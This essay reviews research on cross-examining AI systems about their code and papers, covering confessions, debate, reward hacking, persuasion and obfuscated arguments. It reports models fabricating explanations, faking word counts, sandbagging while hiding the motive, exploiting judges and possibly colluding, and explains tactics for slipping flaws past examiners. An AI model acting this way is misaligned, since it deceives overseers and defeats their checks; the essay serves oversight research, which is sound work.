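In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024) asked AI models the kind of questions that students face about their own code. GPT-3.5 wrote 60 short Python programs, ten for each of six exercises, and all of them passed their tests. A tool then generated 399 multiple-choice questions about the programs. GPT-3.5 answered 69% correctly and GPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

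Neither model was quite in an author's position. GPT-4 hadn't written the programs, and GPT-3.5 received them in a new conversation, so it had to read them like anyone else. GPT-4 always identified a function's parameters but correctly listed the values a variable would take only 70% of the time. Students in earlier studies scored lower, between 30% and 50%, on similar questions about their own programs.

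All the programs worked, so an examiner who treated a wrong answer as a sign of a faulty program would have been wrong every time. The explanations given with the wrong answers were sometimes more useful. In 14 of GPT-4's 47 wrong answers, the model gave its answer first, began a correct explanation, and then made something up to fit the answer. When asked where a loop ended, for example, it chose line 6, then explained that line 7 was inside the loop and concluded that the loop ended on line 6. An examiner who knew no Python could have caught that mistake from the response alone. In a small informal test, Lehtinen and colleagues found signs that asking for the explanation before the answer reduced this problem.

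An examiner can also ask a model whether its code is correct. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2024) gives examples in which ChatGPT approved some of its own faulty code. In another example, it approved a correct program when asked directly but rejected it when asked a guiding question.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for DeepSeek-V3. As problems got harder, the model became worse at judging whether people's solutions were correct, but on the hardest problems it became better at judging its own. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model can recognize its own mistakes. But a habit of calling any complicated solution wrong would also have improved the model's score, because its own solutions to the hardest problems were often wrong.

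Exercises like these are rarely long enough to contain a global flaw. A model can read all of a ten- or twenty-line program at once, and the program may not have a second component whose assumptions could conflict with those of the first.

### Asking a model to confess

An examiner normally has to suspect something before asking about it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a general question that can be put to a model after any task. The model is asked to report on how well its last answer met its instructions, and OpenAI calls this report a confession. In it, the model lists everything the answer should have achieved, including unstated objectives, and judges whether the answer achieved each one. It also lists any uncertainties or difficult choices.

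OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when its answers fell short. A separate model scored each confession only for honesty, and that score didn't affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a failure didn't reduce that reward. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted, but wrote in its confession that it hadn't met the word counts.

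Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI describes this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of failures that went unconfessed must have been higher. For example, that share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

Almost all of these omissions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. This is good news about honesty, but it limits how well confessions can expose global flaws, because an author who never considered that the ledger might take 12 seconds can't report that oversight. Listing the unstated objectives could still help. A model that writes down "each customer pays once" then has to decide whether its design guarantees that, which may lead it to trace a charge. OpenAI's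 tests covered cheating, invented facts and broken instructions, so they don't show whether this would work.

OpenAI also trained the model with a judge too weak to count words reliably. The model got better at fooling the judge in its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting a failure is easier than inventing a convincing denial. An admission is also easier to check because it points the judge to a particular fault in the answer. Such admissions would likewise help an examiner checking a large codebase.

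Barak and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, also compared a newer model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a definite failure instead of saying it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. An examiner who read such a confession could still attribute the wrong answers to lack of ability.

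They acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what it is asked about but leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. They also suspect that a model can report better on its own work than on another model's, since it can still draw on its internal activity from the task, but they haven't tested this. Comparing the two kinds of report would help show how much an examiner gains by questioning the copy that did the work.

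### When an AI system writes a whole paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. One agent studied how to control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other tried to build an alarm for when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

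The reviewers read the papers but did not question the agents. They filled in a conference review form, which has a section for questions whose answers might change the reviewer's opinion. At a conference, the authors could reply to these questions, but Kirgis and colleagues report no replies from the agents.

One of the unanswered questions was about a possible global flaw. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on alarms, noticed that section 3.2 and Appendix B described completely different statistical tests for setting off the alarm. Nguyen asked which test had produced the results in a table, and wrote that the answer could change the score. Nguyen could find the conflict by reading the paper, but resolving it would have required asking the agent or looking in its code, and the agent's answer would have needed checking against the code anyway.

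In the paper on personality, the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of it. Either step might seem reasonable alone, but together they could make the method look more successful than it was. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, asked how much of the measured effect came from this overlap. The agent would have had to measure the trait in another way to answer him, because explaining its reasoning couldn't have settled the question.

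The agents received criticism from AI reviewers while they worked. Some reviewers were separate copies of the agents that saw only the finished PDF, and others were outside tools. The separate copies never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that Nguyen and Africa later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same weak research designs. This is discouraging for cross-examination, because each caveat removes a possible contradiction without improving the research. Nguyen praised the honest account of limitations in the paper and still gave it the lowest score. Both papers were bad, so nobody could tell whether the AI reviewers recognized bad work or rejected everything.

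An oral defense might have been difficult in any case, because a software fault forced one agent to restart its session five times and the other 14 times, and each agent lost some of its accumulated context with every restart. By the end, an agent asked about a choice from the first day might have had to rely only on its project files and log.

The reviewers examined two papers and knew that AI had written both. They could also compare the papers with their own months of work on the same questions, which most examiners can't do. A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

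### AI systems that reply to reviewers

Some systems do write replies. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an AI research system in which one agent reviews a draft paper and asks questions about it. Other agents plan and run experiments to answer the questions, then revise the paper to include the results. For a question like Africa's, running an experiment is better than giving an explanation. But the paper changes during the examination, so an examiner who wants to know whether the original was coherent should keep a copy of it.

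Reviews of AI-written papers are more often based on the paper alone. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) uses a model to read a paper's PDF and write a review, including questions, in the format of a major conference. It does this five times, and a model then combines the reviews. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers read only the papers and judged them good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference. That project has published its five papers, the reviews, the responses and the code, so other researchers could check whether the responses were true.

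A persuasive reply to reviewers doesn't have to come from the author. *Paper2Rebuttal* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people answer reviews of their own papers. It splits the reviews into separate concerns, finds relevant passages in the manuscript, searches outside literature where necessary, and plans the response before drafting it. The system took no part in the research, so it is like a student who has studied somebody else's program. If it can write a good rebuttal from the manuscript, then a good rebuttal from an AI author is weak evidence that the author remembers or understands how it did the work.

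Replies can also contain commitments. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study that counted an average of 11.8 commitments per paper, of which about a quarter, or roughly three per paper, were unfulfilled.

None of the studies described here questioned an AI author about a whole codebase, design or paper and counted the global flaws that its answers exposed. Kirgis and colleagues made part of such a test possible by releasing the log of the personality project. Researchers could put Africa's questions to one copy of the model with the log and another with only the paper, then compare their answers with what the agent actually did. To count flaws, they would also need papers or programs with known conflicts between their parts, and a comparison group of examiners who spent the same amount of time reading but asked no questions.

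## Would questioning still work on an AI trained to pass it?

A developer could train an AI system to do well when defending its work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more common. If the score depends on how well the model defends its work, training will strengthen whatever satisfies the examiner, which could be better work or more persuasive defenses of bad work. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, training could turn ordinary authors into fluent ones, whose clean answers are almost no evidence that a design is sound, without fixing any flaws in their designs.

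On the other hand, if the questions vary enough, the easiest way for a model to pass may be to make the parts of its work fit together. A model that has built a sound payment service can answer any question about it by reading the code, while one that is bluffing has to invent behavior the code doesn't have, then keep the invention consistent with its other answers and with any file the examiner opens.

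This argument is weaker when a bluff needs fewer false answers. Suppose an examiner checks one answer in ten against the code, and a check always exposes a false answer. A bluff that needs ten false answers goes undetected 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a bluff that needs one goes undetected 90% of the time. Hiding the double payment takes only one false answer, the claim that the ledger rejects duplicates. So varied questions probably discourage work that is bad throughout more than they discourage good work with one global flaw. The argument also holds only if the model is capable of sound work. If it isn't, training can reward only bluffing.

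### What training against a judge does

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this pressure on mathematics problems. They trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was right. Neither model saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them.

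The model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which is called reward hacking.

The researchers then added a critic, the same model with different instructions. The critic argued that the solver's solution was wrong and gained whatever reward the solver lost. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. With a weaker judge, the hacking came sooner, but another round of argument compensated for this.

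The critic also exploited the judge in early experiments, winning almost every exchange with longer and longer critiques because the judge favored long text. The researchers got their good results only after limiting critiques to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post about the paper that even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. They suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed judge will find the judge's weaknesses unless something else in the training prevents it.

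Unlike in an oral defense, the judge asked no questions and each problem had one right answer. But an examiner whose verdict is used as a training reward is in the same position. Without the correct answers, a developer would have seen only the rising scores.

### One advocate or two

Kenton and colleagues' critic comes from research on debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer. Questioning an AI author is closer to consultancy, although nobody assigns the author a wrong answer to defend.

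Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Kenton and colleagues summarize Michael and colleagues (2023) as finding that debate helped judges when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, as would be the case for an overseer who hasn't read a codebase. A 2024 study led by Kenton got less consistent results when the debaters had no extra information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported that training the debaters also helped the judge, which an earlier attempt had not clearly shown.

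Debate and consultancy differ in the number of advocates, so comparing them can't show what the judge's own questions add. To measure that, researchers have to run the same procedure twice, once with a judge who can ask questions and once with a judge who can only read.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a related question, whether a judge benefits from hearing more from the author. A stronger model, the author, solved problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions. In some conditions the author then explained its answer over several turns, and in others a critic, free to agree or disagree, commented once. The judge never asked questions. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, and a perfect judge would score 1.

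| Task | Author and judge | Solution only | Author explains further | One critique added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
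| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 |

The judge did worse on all three math comparisons after the author explained itself at length. When Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the extra explanation led judges to agree with wrong answers. The explanation made little difference on code and logic. A single critique helped a lot in four of the eight rows, mostly by giving the judge a concrete reason to reject a wrong solution, such as a test case that broke the code. Letting both sides reply after the critique added almost nothing.

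The judges often just followed the critic. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) concludes that a critic helps only if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can, and if the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the pairings where debate failed, judges verified far less after a critic had spoken.

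### How well people resist a persuasive AI

Recent evidence on persuasion gives reason to worry that an AI could fool a human examiner, though a human might be harder to fool than a small model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change British participants' views on policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They moved participants' agreement 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI system increased the average donation per participant by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

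The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' feeling that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

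These participants were forming opinions on policy and had no code to inspect. An engineer looking for faults in a payment service should do better. Limiting the length of answers still seems worthwhile, as it did with the critic in the math experiment, although Kenton and colleagues think their limit also kept the critic from explaining some points clearly.

### Questioning an earlier copy

An author trained to survive questions may learn to use words it can reinterpret later. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from debates between people about physics puzzles. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills from the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. On one reading the displacement increases but water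 need not spill, and on the other the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched between the two readings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

The payment service's author could do the same with the sentence "The retry is safe because the first attempt failed." "Failed" could mean that the service got no reply, which did happen, but the ledger may still charge the customer. The retry would be safe if "failed" meant that the ledger made no entry, but that claim is false after a 12-second delay.

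The proposed remedy is a form of cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask that copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the argument, what the statement meant. The opponent can ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copy consistently says that "failed" means "no reply", the opponent attacks the conclusion that the retry is safe. If it consistently says "failed" means "no entry", the opponent attacks the claim itself. If its answers conflict, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

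This rule is easier to apply to AI systems than to people, because a developer can reload a saved copy of an AI. The human version needs workarounds such as two-person teams, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had not tested. In their theoretical model, where debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge can also settle a much larger class of problems with the rule. But they were concerned that if the rule were used in training, the game might never settle into a stable pattern, because a debater gains by agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model.

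### Flaws that nobody can locate

Cross-examination forces an author to commit to one meaning, but the opponent still has to know which step to attack. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X, then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. Questioning earlier copies of the dishonest debater doesn't help, because they don't know either. Barnes and Christiano doubt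 that this trick would work in practice, but they could construct subtler arguments of the same kind for every physics question they were studying.

The same problem could arise with a large design. An AI author might defend a codebase by claiming that each of 1,000 interactions between its parts is safe, when in fact one is unsafe. An examiner who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If 200 were unsafe, the chance of finding at least one would be about 99%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. One clash between two parts is usually enough to overturn a claim that a system has no global flaw.

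Reviewers can check a claim about software by running a test, which often wasn't possible with the physics puzzles. The double payment is easy to find once someone delays the ledger by 12 seconds and counts the charges. But a fault that appears only when six rare conditions coincide would be much more like an obfuscated argument.

### Estimating where the flaws might be

Debate is attractive for code because it can narrow a large dispute to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer who claims that a function returns the wrong value. The AI author traces the function, the reviewer disputes one step that calls a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code,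 but this works only if the reviewer can find the weak step.

Their new protocol removes this requirement. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick one of these claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

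Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps the prover, and the estimator doesn't need to find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win only under two main assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller question its argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

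If two-thirds of published studies favor a drug, the claim that most studies favor it is stable with ρ = 4. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its claims to be true, ρ is 10, and a 2% doubt about each claim can become a 20% doubt about the conclusion. Many correct arguments that a system fits together have this form. The protocol would reject them because it can't distinguish them from incorrect ones. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting an incorrect one, but it would make the method less useful for finding out which designs are sound.

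An author can make its case more robust with overlapping evidence. For the payment service, it could supply tests with the ledger delayed by 5, 12 and 15 seconds, a log showing that retries carry the original identifier, and a count of duplicate charges from a trial run. The estimator might then doubt any one of these and still accept the conclusion.

The guarantee also depends on people judging the final small claims correctly, and the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the original theorem defined stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the game on long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still report misaligned incentives.

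### Safeguards for an AI defense

The most basic precaution is to withhold the questions until the work is final. A model that expects a question about slow replies may repair the retry code, which is welcome, or may only prepare an answer. Keeping an unalterable copy of the code also prevents the model from presenting a repair it has just invented as part of the original work. But secrecy becomes less effective during training, because a model that has been through thousands of defenses will learn what examiners tend to ask. To check for this, a developer could train the model on questions about timing and units, then examine it on questions about access permissions. If it defends flawed work much more smoothly on the familiar topics, it has learned how to answer the kinds of questions it was trained on. None of the experiments described here tried this.

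An examiner can easily put the same question to separate copies of the AI. For example, five copies, each with the full working record, could be asked what the ledger does with a request that the payment service has abandoned. If three say the ledger cancels the request and two say it completes it, someone should check the code. Unlike repeated challenges in one conversation, this puts no pressure on any copy to back down. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the copies can share a false belief, as ChatGPT did about the octahedron, and training might teach them to give the same safe answer. The 2020 debate rules support the idea in theory, but nobody in the work described here has measured how many global flaws it finds.

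The examiner can also require every answer to cite the artifact. An author who says "the ledger rejects duplicates" would have to cite the lines that compare identifiers, and a program could confirm that those lines exist. This should stop outright inventions, but an author could still cite a real duplicate check and leave out that each retry gets a new identifier. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could mislead this way, using claims that were each correct. The examiner therefore needs a citation for each link between the two programs, including the line that puts the identifier on the retry. This is a sensible rule for any design review, although these experiments don't show how much it would help.

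A rival that chooses the questions has the best experimental support, because adding a critic helped in both the math training and several of Elasky and colleagues' comparisons. However, those critics argued or commented rather than questioning an author. If the rival is rewarded for persuading the judge, it may learn to be forceful instead of finding real flaws. For software, the developer could reward it only when it produces a test that fails, such as one where a single charge and a 12-second delay produce two ledger entries. This works less well for a research plan, which nobody can test that quickly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that two AI systems that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so a developer would need to start this training before the systems become misaligned.

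A developer can measure how often the examination works, which none of these precautions does, by giving examiners a mixture of sound and deliberately flawed systems and counting the flaws they catch and the false alarms they raise. A precise estimate takes more cases than one might expect. If examiners catch 12 flaws out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%.

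How the developer plants the flaw also matters. If someone secretly edits the finished code so that each retry gets a new identifier, the author will describe the original design, and its answers will conflict with the code. That makes the flaw easier to catch than a natural one, where the author's mistaken belief and its code agree. A more realistic method is to mislead the author before it starts, for example by telling it that the ledger always replies within five seconds. The author would then base both the service and its explanation on the same false assumption. Including a comparison group of reviewers who only read the same systems would show whether the questions add anything.

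A developer who trains a model on its defenses would have to repeat this test as training continues, using flaws the model hasn't seen. Kenton and colleagues needed to know the right answers to tell that their judge was failing, and in a codebase, planted flaws are the nearest substitute for known answers. If the model passes more of its defenses while examiners catch fewer of the planted flaws, it is learning to get past the examiners.
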